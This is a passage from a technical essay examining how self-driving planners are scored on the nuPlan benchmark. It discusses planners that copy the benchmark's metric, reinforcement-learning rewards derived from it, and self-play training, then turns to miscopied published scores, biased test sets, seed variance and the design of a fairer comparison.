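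PDM-Closed also runs each proposal through a faster version of nuPlan's controller and bicycle model, with the same parameters, so it can predict almost exactly where nuPlan will move the car. Dauner and colleagues say this is why PDM-Hybrid matches or beats the recorded human on Val14, who scores 94 in non-reactive mode and 80 in reactive mode without any such correction. In reactive mode, the planner and benchmark overlap further because nuPlan's traffic also follows IDM.

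### A worked example

Suppose the car is on a street with a limit of 10 m/s and a row of parked cars on the right. The human driver drove at 10 m/s for the full 15 seconds. The planner has proposals at 10, 8 and 6 m/s, all on the same path, 60 cm from the parked cars. All three are smooth and free of forecast collisions, so a scorer like PDM-Closed's ranks them by progress alone.

An independent cost could also count lost progress but add a term for the harm if someone stepped out between the parked cars. Harm grows roughly with the square of speed, so one version, with $v$ in m/s, is

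$$\text{cost}(v) = \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right) + 0.6\left(\frac{v}{10}\right)^2$$

| Speed | Metric-like scorer (higher is better) | Independent cost (lower is better) | nuPlan score for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 8 m/s | 0.92 | 0.58 | 93.8 |
| 6 m/s | 0.83 | 0.62 | 87.5 |

The metric-like scorer picks 10 m/s and the independent cost picks 8 m/s. Nobody steps out in the recording, so neither car hits anything, but the slower car scores 6 points lower. It would be hard to argue that it drove worse, since with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s² it could stop in 9.3 m, compared with 13.3 m for the faster one. nuPlan's score doesn't reward this shorter stopping distance, because it has no term for passing distance and its time-to-collision metric ignores a parked car that the tested car is driving parallel to.

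All-or-nothing terms can give different scores to drives that are even more alike. Passengers would hardly notice the difference between braking at 4.0 and 4.2 m/s², but only the second breaks nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² and loses 12.5 points. A scorer with the same limit steers the planner away from the harder stop, whereas a penalty that rises smoothly with braking has no jump at 4.05 m/s².

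An independent cost can also move closer to the metric through tuning. A developer who adjusts the 0.6 in the formula to get the best nuPlan score can choose any value below about 0.56, which makes 10 m/s the lowest-cost option. The planner then drives the way nuPlan rewards, even though it contains none of nuPlan's formula.

### Look's textbook planners on nuPlan

Look, who swapped textbook planners into UniAD, also ran all sixteen on nuPlan. The planners received labelled objects, constant-velocity forecasts and the map, much as PDM-Closed does, but chose trajectories using their own cost functions. The lattice planner's cost function, for instance, covers comfort, speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the road. The test therefore partly controls for the effect of copying the benchmark's metric.

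| Planner | Val14 non-reactive | Val14 reactive | Test14-hard non-reactive | Test14-hard reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Lattice on the route's centre line | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Hybrid A* with optimizer | 81.6 | 84.0 | 65.6 | 72.9 |

(Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed 76.1 on the last test. The table's 75.2 matches other published tables, and 76.1 is PDM-Hybrid's score in the nuPlan-R comparison, so the abstract may quote the wrong planner.)

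On ordinary scenes, the best textbook planner scores less than 3 points below PDM-Closed without using a copy of the metric. That gap doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. A planner that made the cautious choice in the parked-car example in 45% of scenarios, and otherwise matched PDM-Closed, would also finish 2.8 points behind. Look gives only total scores for nuPlan, so readers can't tell whether the lattice planner crashed more often or just drove more slowly.

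The lattice planner's lead on Test14-hard means less because of how that set was chosen. Even there, only four of the sixteen planners beat PDM-Closed in reactive mode, and none beat it on Val14 in non-reactive mode.

The control is partial because Look tuned the cost weights and clearance margins by random search on 84 training scenarios, using the official non-reactive score as the target, so only the form of the cost is independent of nuPlan. The lattice planner also generates different proposals, with a wider choice of sideways offsets and end speeds. If its proposals are better than PDM-Closed's, the benefit of PDM-Closed's scorer could be larger than the comparison shows.

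A cleaner test would keep the proposals fixed and change only the scorer. Wang and colleagues came close to this with FlowDrive*, where scoring comfort and time to collision as well as progress added 1.3 to 2 points. Some of that gain may reflect better driving, because time to collision is worth checking regardless of the benchmark. Both comparisons suggest that a metric-like scorer adds perhaps 1 to 3 points, as large as most gaps between the leading planners on Val14.

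Changing the benchmark can matter much more. Hybrid A* with the optimizer ranked first of the sixteen on HUGSIM but tenth on Val14 in non-reactive mode. The perception, scenes and tuning also changed, but the ranking fell partly because searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane, which only nuPlan penalizes.

### How the metric gets into training

The metric can influence even a purely learned planner through its training. This is less of a concern when a network only imitates human drivers. In reinforcement learning, however, a planner learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, which its designers can base on the metric.

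Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, made agreement with the metric a design principle. At each time step $t$, their planner receives

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for a lesser fault such as speeding. A collision ends the run, so the car can't collect anything more, and $T$ is a small extra penalty at that point. The best possible driving under this reward is also the best possible driving under the benchmark's score. Jaeger and colleagues make that argument for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For nuPlan they added a constant bonus per step, because a nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early.

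This design is a reasonable response to a problem with older rewards, which add up separate terms for speed, position and heading that networks learn to exploit. One network sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because it was rewarded for standing still at red lights and the next red light would come soon.

The reward in *PlannerRFT* is even closer to nuPlan's metric. It uses nuPlan's terms and official weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2 to continue training a diffusion planner that had learned by imitation. Because the recording of the human driver is available during training, the reward can also measure progress against that driver, which PDM-Closed's scorer can't do. The training also simulates the car with a version of PDM-Closed's controller code.

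*CarPlanner* takes account of what the metric measures both in training and at run time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues rewarded the network for staying close to the human driver's path and penalized it for collisions and leaving the road. With the penalties alone, the car learned to stand still, since it starts in a safe place and can only incur a penalty by moving. That version scored 32 on Test14 in non-reactive mode, compared with 90 for the path reward alone and 94 for both. At run time, a rule-based selector adds scores for safety, progress and comfort to the network's own. Zhang and colleagues list CarPlanner under reinforcement learning because they sort planners by how they generate trajectories, but it is a hybrid planner by the definition used here. It beat PDM-Closed on Test14 in non-reactive mode, 94.1 to 90.1, and narrowly lost in reactive mode, 91.1 to 91.6.

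A network can also learn to imitate a rule-based scorer. Look describes Hydra-MDP as a model that scores many proposals with components distilled from human and rule-based teachers. Distillation means training a network to reproduce another system's output, here the scores a hand-written scorer gives each proposal. While driving, the network predicts those scores from sensor data, so it no longer needs the original scorer.

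Researchers test Hydra-MDP on NAVSIM, whose PDM score derives from PDM-Closed's scorer. The score multiplies collision and drivable-area terms by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. A model that learns to predict these scores has trained on the benchmark's own scoring rules, even though it is purely learned at run time.

The table shows how several planners use the metric and how they score on Val14. The planners in the last two rows were trained by self-play, driving among copies of themselves.

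| Planner | How nuPlan's metric reaches it | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner, no rules | not directly (imitates human drivers) | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| PlannerRFT | training reward with nuPlan's terms and weights | 90.0 | 84.5 |
| CaRL | training reward designed to agree with a driving score | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Look's lattice planner | cost weights tuned on the official score | 90.0 | 90.4 |
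| PDM-Closed | scorer at run time | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | not directly (trained in its own simulator) | – | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | reward settings chosen for each benchmark | – | 94.2 |

Training on the metric doesn't guarantee a high score. PlannerRFT used a reward nearly identical to the metric's formula but gained only about 1.5 points in reactive mode over the planner it started from. CaRL scored 6 points more with a simpler reward. PlannerRFT's simulator replays recorded traffic, so the network never trained among IDM cars. Its training also includes a term that keeps it close to imitation to prevent collapse. Either could explain the small gain.

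### High scores without nuPlan's data

GIGAFLOW is the strongest evidence that a planner doesn't need to use a metric to score well on it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) trained it on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving among copies of itself, using no data from nuPlan or the two other benchmarks on which they tested it. They report a score of 93.8, compared with 92.2 and 92.1 for the best earlier planners.

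*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh et al., 2026) lists the separate terms behind these totals. GIGAFLOW scores 93.6 for progress and PDM-Closed 90.3, which accounts for about 1 of the 1.7 points between their totals because progress has a weight of 5 out of 16. GIGAFLOW also scores slightly better on collisions (98.4 to 97.9) and comfort (96.4 to 94.7), and the two planners tie on time to collision. So a planner trained elsewhere beat PDM-Closed mostly by making more progress without more close calls. PDM-Closed optimizes almost the same formula nuPlan uses for scoring, but it can only choose from 15 proposals and relies on a crude forecast.

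Wu and colleagues' own planner, TerraZero, also learns by self-play without any human driving data. It scored 94.2 on Val14 and 70.9 on interPlan with one set of network weights. It is less independent of nuPlan than GIGAFLOW, though. Its training maps include nuPlan's four cities, and its developers chose its reward settings separately for each benchmark. The network takes these settings as an input, so the developers can make its driving brisker or gentler after training. This is a little like Look's tuning, since changing a few numbers can bring the driving style closer to one that scores well on a particular metric.

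Wu and colleagues also give an example of the problem with choosing settings on a single benchmark. SPDM, a rule-based planner, extends PDM-Closed with more varied proposals. With 15 proposals per step, it scored 92.3 on Val14 and 42.0 on interPlan. With 60, it scored 91.6 and 63.7. A developer who looked only at Val14 would choose 15 and score more than 20 points lower on interPlan.

Self-play doesn't easily avoid the problem, because it also needs a hand-written reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies based on GIGAFLOW's ideas but trained only on a map of the city of Tartu. They performed worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and on Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. The likely causes included exploiting the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignoring stop signs and relying too much on other cars to give way. A reward written without a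 benchmark in mind can still have loopholes, and there may be no published score that exposes them.

### How far the defence holds

There is a reasonable defence of planners that score themselves this way. A planner chooses actions to serve an objective, and engineers have long written objectives as cost functions. If nuPlan's designers described good driving well, it would be odd to ask a planner to aim at something else. Le Large and colleagues, whose Mosaic also uses a score modelled on nuPlan's, point out that their scorer uses only past observations and predictions, not the true future.

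I think any planner should avoid crashes, stay on the road and keep out of oncoming traffic. These are the most important terms in the benchmark's score, and PDM-Closed's results shouldn't be discounted because it checks for them. Knowing the scoring formula also isn't enough to produce the score, since PDM-Closed loses six points without its forecasts.

The defence is weaker for the metric's arbitrary choices, such as the comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² or the equal weights for progress and time to collision. Mosaic's score hardly changed when Le Large and colleagues halved or doubled two of its weights, but Mosaic only chooses between two trajectories, which often tie. They also didn't remove any terms or replace the scorer with a different kind of cost function.

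A planner that copies a benchmark's metric also copies its omissions, so the benchmark can't detect the errors that result. PDM-Closed's scorer shares nuPlan's exemption for being hit from behind, so a proposal that brakes hard in front of a close follower gets no collision penalty from either the planner or the benchmark. The exemption makes sense in a simulator with replayed cars, but on a real road the driver behind might be hurt. Neither the planner nor the benchmark scores passing distance, so in the parked-car example a close pass at full speed gets full marks from both.

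The copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model is the hardest part to defend, because it is exact knowledge of the simulator rather than an objective. A planner on a real car would also predict how the car responds to its commands, but its model would have errors that vary with load, tyres and weather. A similar mismatch may be one reason PLUTO's rule layer lowered its score on delivery vehicles. Dauner and colleagues' ablation kept the simulation step, so it doesn't show how many points the exact copy adds.

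## What published score tables leave out

A reader couldn't safely rank planners by comparing tables from different papers, even if no planner copied nuPlan's scoring formula. Papers define the categories differently and use the same name for different sets of test scenes. They also copy numbers from each other, sometimes wrongly, and rarely report how much a score changes from one training run to the next.

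### What counts as a hybrid

Karnchanachari and colleagues label the top four entries of the 2023 nuPlan challenge as rules plus learned refinement, learning plus an optimizer, learning plus collision checking, and learning plus hierarchical game theory. The labels describe quite different things. In PDM-Hybrid, the winner, the network changed only a part of the plan that the car never drove. In the next two entries, hand-written code corrected or checked a network's output. Game theory models how drivers respond to each other, which a network can do internally, so it is unclear from the fourth label whether that entry had a rule layer.

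Later papers differ on which planners count as hybrid. Cheng and colleagues, who built PLUTO, call a planner purely learned if its network generates the final trajectory, and hybrid if a post-processing module refines or adjusts the network's output. This assumes that the network comes first. DriveIRL fits neither description, because hand-written code generates its trajectories and a network picks one. Karnchanachari and colleagues count that arrangement as hybrid. Alipour Sormoli and colleagues go further and include a network that has learned to reproduce an optimizer's solutions, even if the optimizer never runs in the car.

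| Design | Label in the literature | What runs in the car |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | rules plus learned refinement (Karnchanachari and colleagues) | rules only, as far as the driving goes |
| PLUTO without its rule layer | pure learning (Cheng and colleagues); learned, with an asterisk (Zheng and colleagues) | network only |
| Diffusion Planner with guidance | learned (Zheng and colleagues) | network and hand-written energy functions |
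| FlowDrive* | hybrid (Wang and colleagues); learning-based (Le Large and colleagues) | network and rule layer |
| Network trained on an optimizer's solutions | hybrid (Alipour Sormoli and colleagues) | network only |

The asterisk marks learned planners that receive reference lines from a hand-written search. Before PLUTO's network runs, a search program starts from each lane segment near the car, follows the connections between lanes and joins their centre lines into possible routes. The network then builds its proposals along these routes. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes planning easier than it is for other learned planners. That seems right, since the search partly determines which manoeuvres the network can propose, but the difference is one of degree, because their own Diffusion Planner receives the lanes along its route as an input. The asterisk also affects the ranking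 on Test14 in non-reactive mode, where PLUTO without rules scored 89.90 and Diffusion Planner 89.19. Diffusion Planner leads the learned planners there only if PLUTO is excluded. Wang and colleagues reprinted these scores without the asterisk.

Guidance is harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues present it as a way to improve the model itself, in contrast to post-processing, but by the definition used here it makes Diffusion Planner a hybrid. Wang and colleagues call FlowDrive* a hybrid; it also steers the sampling by hand, although it has a rule-based scorer as well. Zheng and colleagues' main table has rows for the network and for the network with a refinement module, but none for the network with guidance. The "learned" row is therefore probably unguided, and a developer who used guidance alone could list the result under either heading.

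Three of the papers, including Le Large and colleagues' on Mosaic, also group rule-based planners with hybrid ones in their tables and list learned planners separately. This layout helps show whether a network can drive without help from rules, but it obscures whether a network adds anything to them, because the rule-based PDM-Closed looks like another hybrid.

### Different scenes under one name

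Val14 has 1,118 scenarios, unevenly divided among 14 types. Li and colleagues list 100 scenarios of cars starting a left turn, 53 of cars waiting for a pedestrian to cross and only 14 of cars behind a long vehicle. The final score weights every scenario equally, so the pedestrian scenarios make up less than 5% of it. Test14 should have 280 scenarios, 20 of each type, but Li and colleagues count 261.

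Cheng and colleagues' PLUTO results leave out 28 Val14 scenarios that start in a failed state, so they cover 1,090. If that were the only difference between their test and the full one, the scores from both would reveal how each planner did on the missing scenarios, which should be close to zero for everyone. With $S$ for the score on each set, the implied average is

$$\frac{1118\,S_{1118} - 1090\,S_{1090}}{28}$$

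| Planner, reactive mode | Score on 1,118 | Score on 1,090 | Implied average on the missing 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77.33 | 79.31 | 0 |
| PLUTO | 89.88 | 92.06 | 5 |
| Recorded human | 80.32 | 81.24 | 45 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 93.20 | 50 |
| PlanTF | 76.95 | 77.07 | 72 |
| GameFormer | 79.78 | 83.88 | −80 |

The missing scenarios can explain the differences for IDM and PLUTO but not for the other planners, and GameFormer's figure is impossible. The remaining differences must have another cause, such as a different software version or a different copy of the trained network. GameFormer is the clearest case, since Zheng and colleagues trained their own copy with the official code.

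Sometimes two programs share a name. Karnchanachari and colleagues used one version of UrbanDriver for the challenge and another, unreleased version for the experiments in their paper. UrbanDriver's Val14 score is 50 in the interPlan paper and between 64 and 69 in Zheng and colleagues' table.

### Scenes chosen to be hard for one planner

Test14-hard consists of the scenarios on which PDM-Closed did worst, so it favours planners that fail in different scenarios. Suppose two equally good planners, A and B, each fail in 10 of 100 scenarios, independently of each other. A test made up of the 20 scenarios where A did worst would include all 10 of A's failures but only about two of B's, so A would fail half the time and B about one time in ten.

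The published scores show this effect. The table gives how many points each planner loses between Test14 and Test14-hard, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' figures.

| Planner | Points lost, non-reactive | Points lost, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| PLUTO, no rules | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| PlanTF | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Diffusion Planner, no rules | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Recorded human | 8.1 | 7.1 |

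Every planner scores lower on Test14-hard, and so does the recorded human, so the scenes are harder. But in non-reactive mode, PDM-Closed's score drops more than any other. Its drop is almost nine points smaller in reactive mode, while the other drops differ by about two points at most between the modes. This would be expected if Cheng and colleagues, who made the test set for their PlanTF paper, picked the scenes from non-reactive runs. In that case, the non-reactive column is the more biased of the two, and it is also where the hybrids have their largest leads over PDM-Closed.

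### Copied and miscopied numbers

Running every rival planner takes a lot of computing, so researchers often reprint published scores. Wang and colleagues say most of the scores in their main table come from earlier publications. Some of these scores differ from the ones first published.

| Score | One published value | Another published value |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO, Val14 reactive | 76.88 (Zheng and colleagues) | 89.88 (Wang and colleagues) |
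| Diffusion Planner without rules, Val14 reactive | 82.80 (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.38 (Wang and colleagues) |
| PDM-Open, Test14-hard reactive | 35.83 (Zheng and colleagues) | 33.53 (Wang and colleagues) |
| IDM, Test14 reactive | 74.42 (Zheng and colleagues) | 72.42 (Li and colleagues) |

Most of these differences are small, but the PLUTO error changes the conclusion. The 76.88 listed for PLUTO with its rule layer belongs in the Test14-hard column. It makes the rules appear to lower PLUTO's score by about a point, from 78.11, when they raise it by about 12. The error also makes Diffusion Planner without rules look 6 points better than PLUTO with rules, when it is 7 points worse.

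Li and colleagues also reran Diffusion Planner from its public checkpoint and got 82.88, which supports the 82.80. But Le Large and colleagues repeat the 82.38 in the Mosaic paper. Cheng and colleagues' PLUTO table probably contains an error too, since it gives IDM 79.31 in both reactive and non-reactive mode, while other tables have it about two points lower in non-reactive mode.

Some scores are hard for anyone outside the original team to check. Li and colleagues say the refinement rules used with Diffusion Planner aren't public, so they reprinted its hybrid scores of 94.26 and 92.90 instead of rerunning it.

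Scores copied correctly from different papers may still not be comparable. The UniAD and VAD papers both report a distance error at 3 seconds on nuScenes, the dataset Look used for his open-loop tests. UniAD's figure is the error at that moment, while VAD's is the average error over all waypoints up to then. If a planner's error grows steadily from 0.2 m at the first waypoint to 1.2 m at the sixth and last, its error is 1.2 m by UniAD's method and 0.7 m by VAD's. Look ran his planners himself, so his errors are comparable with each other, but not necessarily with figures from other papers.

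### How many scenarios separate the leaders

Val14 has 1,118 scenarios, so a planner that turns one complete failure into a perfect drive gains 100/1,118, or about 0.09 points. The table shows the gaps between leading planners as equivalent numbers of scenarios.

| Comparison on Val14 | Non-reactive gap | In scenarios | Reactive gap | In scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic over FlowDrive* | 0.75 | 8 | 1.22 | 14 |
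| FlowDrive* over Diffusion Planner with rules | 0.55 | 6 | 0.06 | less than 1 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules over PDM-Closed | 1.42 | 16 | 0.78 | 9 |
| PLUTO over PDM-Closed | 0.04 | less than 1 | −2.24 | −25 |

Cheng and colleagues presented PLUTO as the first learning-based planner to surpass the best rule-based one. In their own results, it led PDM-Closed by 0.13 points in non-reactive mode, equivalent to between one and two scenarios, but trailed it in reactive mode by the equivalent of about 12 scenarios.

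Li and colleagues compared the Val14 crashes of two versions of PLUTO's network that differ only in random seed. Both versions crashed in the same 23 scenarios, one crashed alone in 19 and the other crashed alone in 20. Their crash totals were nearly equal, but they disagreed in 39 scenarios. If chance decides which version crashes in each of these, the totals will typically differ by about $\sqrt{39} \approx 6$ crashes, which is worth a little over half a point. A gap of one point between two planners could therefore easily be luck, and most of the gaps in the table are smaller than that or only slightly larger.

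This estimate covers only crashes, and it is too pessimistic in one respect. A half-point lead could be real if one planner does slightly better in nearly every scenario. If papers published the score for each scenario, readers could check this by comparing two planners scene by scene.

Scores vary more between training runs in reactive mode. The four versions of PLUTO's network scored between 79.28 and 81.60 there, a spread of 2.3 points, which is larger than the 2.1-point gap between Mosaic and PDM-Closed. Li and colleagues measured this spread without the rule layer, and the rules may well reduce it, but none of the papers on the leading hybrids reports how much scores vary between training runs.

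Li and colleagues also measured how much developers gain by choosing checkpoints on Val14 itself, a habit that spread partly because nuPlan's online benchmark, with its hidden scenes, is no longer available. They made a new validation set, Train14, from the training data and used it instead of Val14 to choose checkpoints for the four versions. In non-reactive mode, the Val14 score of one version fell by 1.1 points and the other three stayed the same. In reactive mode, two of the four fell by 0.8 or 0.9 points.

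The number of candidates a planner keeps can change its ranking. Wang and colleagues kept 30 in FlowDrive*, the number that scored best on Val14. This put it 0.06 points ahead of Diffusion Planner with rules. With 40 candidates, it would have been 0.3 points behind.

### The human row

Many tables begin with the score of the recorded human drive, which on Val14 is 93.53 in non-reactive mode and 80.32 in reactive mode. Zheng and colleagues write that Diffusion Planner with rules surpasses human performance, and in non-reactive mode the margin is 0.73 points, equivalent to eight scenarios. In reactive mode the comparison means little, because IDM controls the cars that the human was responding to.

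The row for replayed human drives helps in interpreting the collision figures. In Cheng and colleagues' PLUTO table, these drives lose 1.24% of the collision points, equivalent to about 14 at-fault crashes in 1,090 scenarios. The human drivers presumably didn't crash 14 times. More likely, the simulated controller strayed from the recorded path or the car ran into a wrongly labelled object. If the same artefacts affect PLUTO with its rules, the planner caused only about five of its 19 crashes, and a rule layer that prevented all five would gain less than half a point.

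The controller changes the human drive's score by about 3 points on Test14 and by more on Test14-hard, where perfect tracking raises the non-reactive score from 85.96 to 91.61. A planner that scored 88 on Test14-hard would beat the human drive only if the human drive was scored with the controller.

Zero isn't a natural reference point for nuPlan scores, because a planner can get about a third of the points without responding to the road or other traffic. nuPlan's simplest baseline drives in a straight line at constant speed and slows down only if it exceeds a maximum speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that it scored 0.32 out of 1 in non-reactive mode and 0.37 in reactive mode.

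### Run time

nuPlan allows a planner one second per step, so one that takes 0.9 seconds loses no points for being slow, but a real car that replans ten times a second has only 0.1 seconds per step. Li and colleagues measured PLUTO at 107 ms per step without its rules and 259 ms with them, so the rule layer accounts for more than half of the computing time. PDM-Closed took 122 ms. Tables that report gains of 4 or 12 points from rules usually leave out the added computing time.

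Published run times for the same planner also vary between papers. Zheng and colleagues report that Diffusion Planner runs at about 20 steps a second, or 50 ms per step. Wang and colleagues measured about 73 ms, with slightly fewer denoising steps, and Li and colleagues measured 159 ms. Le Large and colleagues report 1.4 seconds of computing per scenario for PDM-Closed. A scenario has about 150 steps, so that is 9 ms per step, a thirteenth of Li and colleagues' figure. The hardware certainly differs, and the papers may also time different things, such as the network alone or many scenarios running in parallel. Run times are therefore only useful for comparing planners within one paper.

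On the same hardware, Le Large and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds per scenario for FlowDrive* and 2.0 seconds for Mosaic, which runs both FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed. Adding PDM-Closed takes little extra time because it runs on the CPU while FlowDrive* uses the GPU.

### What a fair comparison would need

A table that ranks finished planners can't show which part of a planner produced the score. A better experiment would run every combination of several proposal sources and several rule layers on the same scenarios. Cheng and colleagues did a small version of this by attaching PLUTO's rule layer to their older network, PlanTF. The scores below are from Val14 with 1,090 scenarios.

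| Network | No rules, non-reactive | PLUTO's rules, non-reactive | No rules, reactive | PLUTO's rules, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 85.30 | 89.96 | 77.07 | 88.08 |
| PLUTO | 89.04 | 93.21 | 80.01 | 92.06 |

In non-reactive mode, the rules added 4.7 points to PlanTF and 4.2 to PLUTO. In reactive mode they added 11.0 and 12.1. The better network was worth 3 to 4 points with or without the rules. To measure how far the benefit of the rules depends on the network, subtract one gain from the other:

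$$I = \big[f(N_2, R) - f(N_2, \varnothing)\big] - \big[f(N_1, R) - f(N_1, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $f(N,R)$ is again the score of network $N$ with rules $R$. With PlanTF as $N_1$ and PLUTO as $N_2$, $I$ is −0.5 in non-reactive mode and +1.0 in reactive mode, which is within the variation between training runs. For these two networks, the contributions of network and rules add up, so each can be measured separately. That may not hold for other networks, because these two come from the same research group and both learned by imitation. A network such as GameFormer's, which drives very poorly without its optimizer, would probably give a very different result.

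The experiment also needs a row for trivial proposals that don't come from a network. PDM-Closed has been the substitute so far, but it uses its own forecasts and emergency brake. An exact test would feed IDM proposals into PLUTO's rule layer.

Diffusion Planner improved with a borrowed, untuned refinement module, which suggests that the module's benefit doesn't depend on careful matching. But Zheng and colleagues also changed the network's sampling temperature, so a fair test would run the network at both temperatures, with and without the module. Mosaic's shared collision check keeps the safety rules constant across two planners, but FlowDrive* also has its own rule-based scorer.

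A full comparison could use these sources of proposals and rule layers:

- **Proposals:** IDM along the lane, a fixed library of recorded manoeuvres that ignores the scene, and at least three networks, including one trained by self-play.
- **Rule layers:** none, a collision check alone, a scorer modelled on nuPlan's metric, and a scorer with an independent cost function.

A score for the collision check alone would probably be the most useful addition, since it would separate the benefit of rejecting trajectories that lead to crashes from the benefit of choosing ones that score well on nuPlan.

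Researchers would also have to fix the test conditions in advance. They would publish the list of scenarios, choose all settings on a separate set such as Train14, and train each network several times. For every combination they would report more than the score:

- **Collisions,** as a count, next to the count for the replayed human drive on the same scenes.
- **Interventions,** meaning the share of steps in which the rules overruled the network's first choice, and the share in which the car made an emergency stop.
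- **Run time** per step, on one computer, with the slowest steps as well as the average.

Intervention counts can change how a result looks by adding information that the score alone doesn't show. Le Large and colleagues found that PDM-Closed as published made an emergency stop in 0.16% of steps, FlowDrive* in 0.29% and Mosaic in 0.12%. Mosaic also crashed less often than the other two, so its lower crash count did not come from more frequent emergency braking.

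All of this is feasible. Five sources of proposals and four rule layers make 20 combinations, and training each of the three networks four times raises the number of versions to 56. At PLUTO's 259 ms per step, one pass through Val14 takes about 12 hours of planning time, so testing all 56 versions in both modes would take about 1,350 hours, or a week on eight machines. Training would take more computing. PLUTO's network needs 45 hours on four graphics cards, so twelve training runs of that size would keep such a machine busy for about three weeks.
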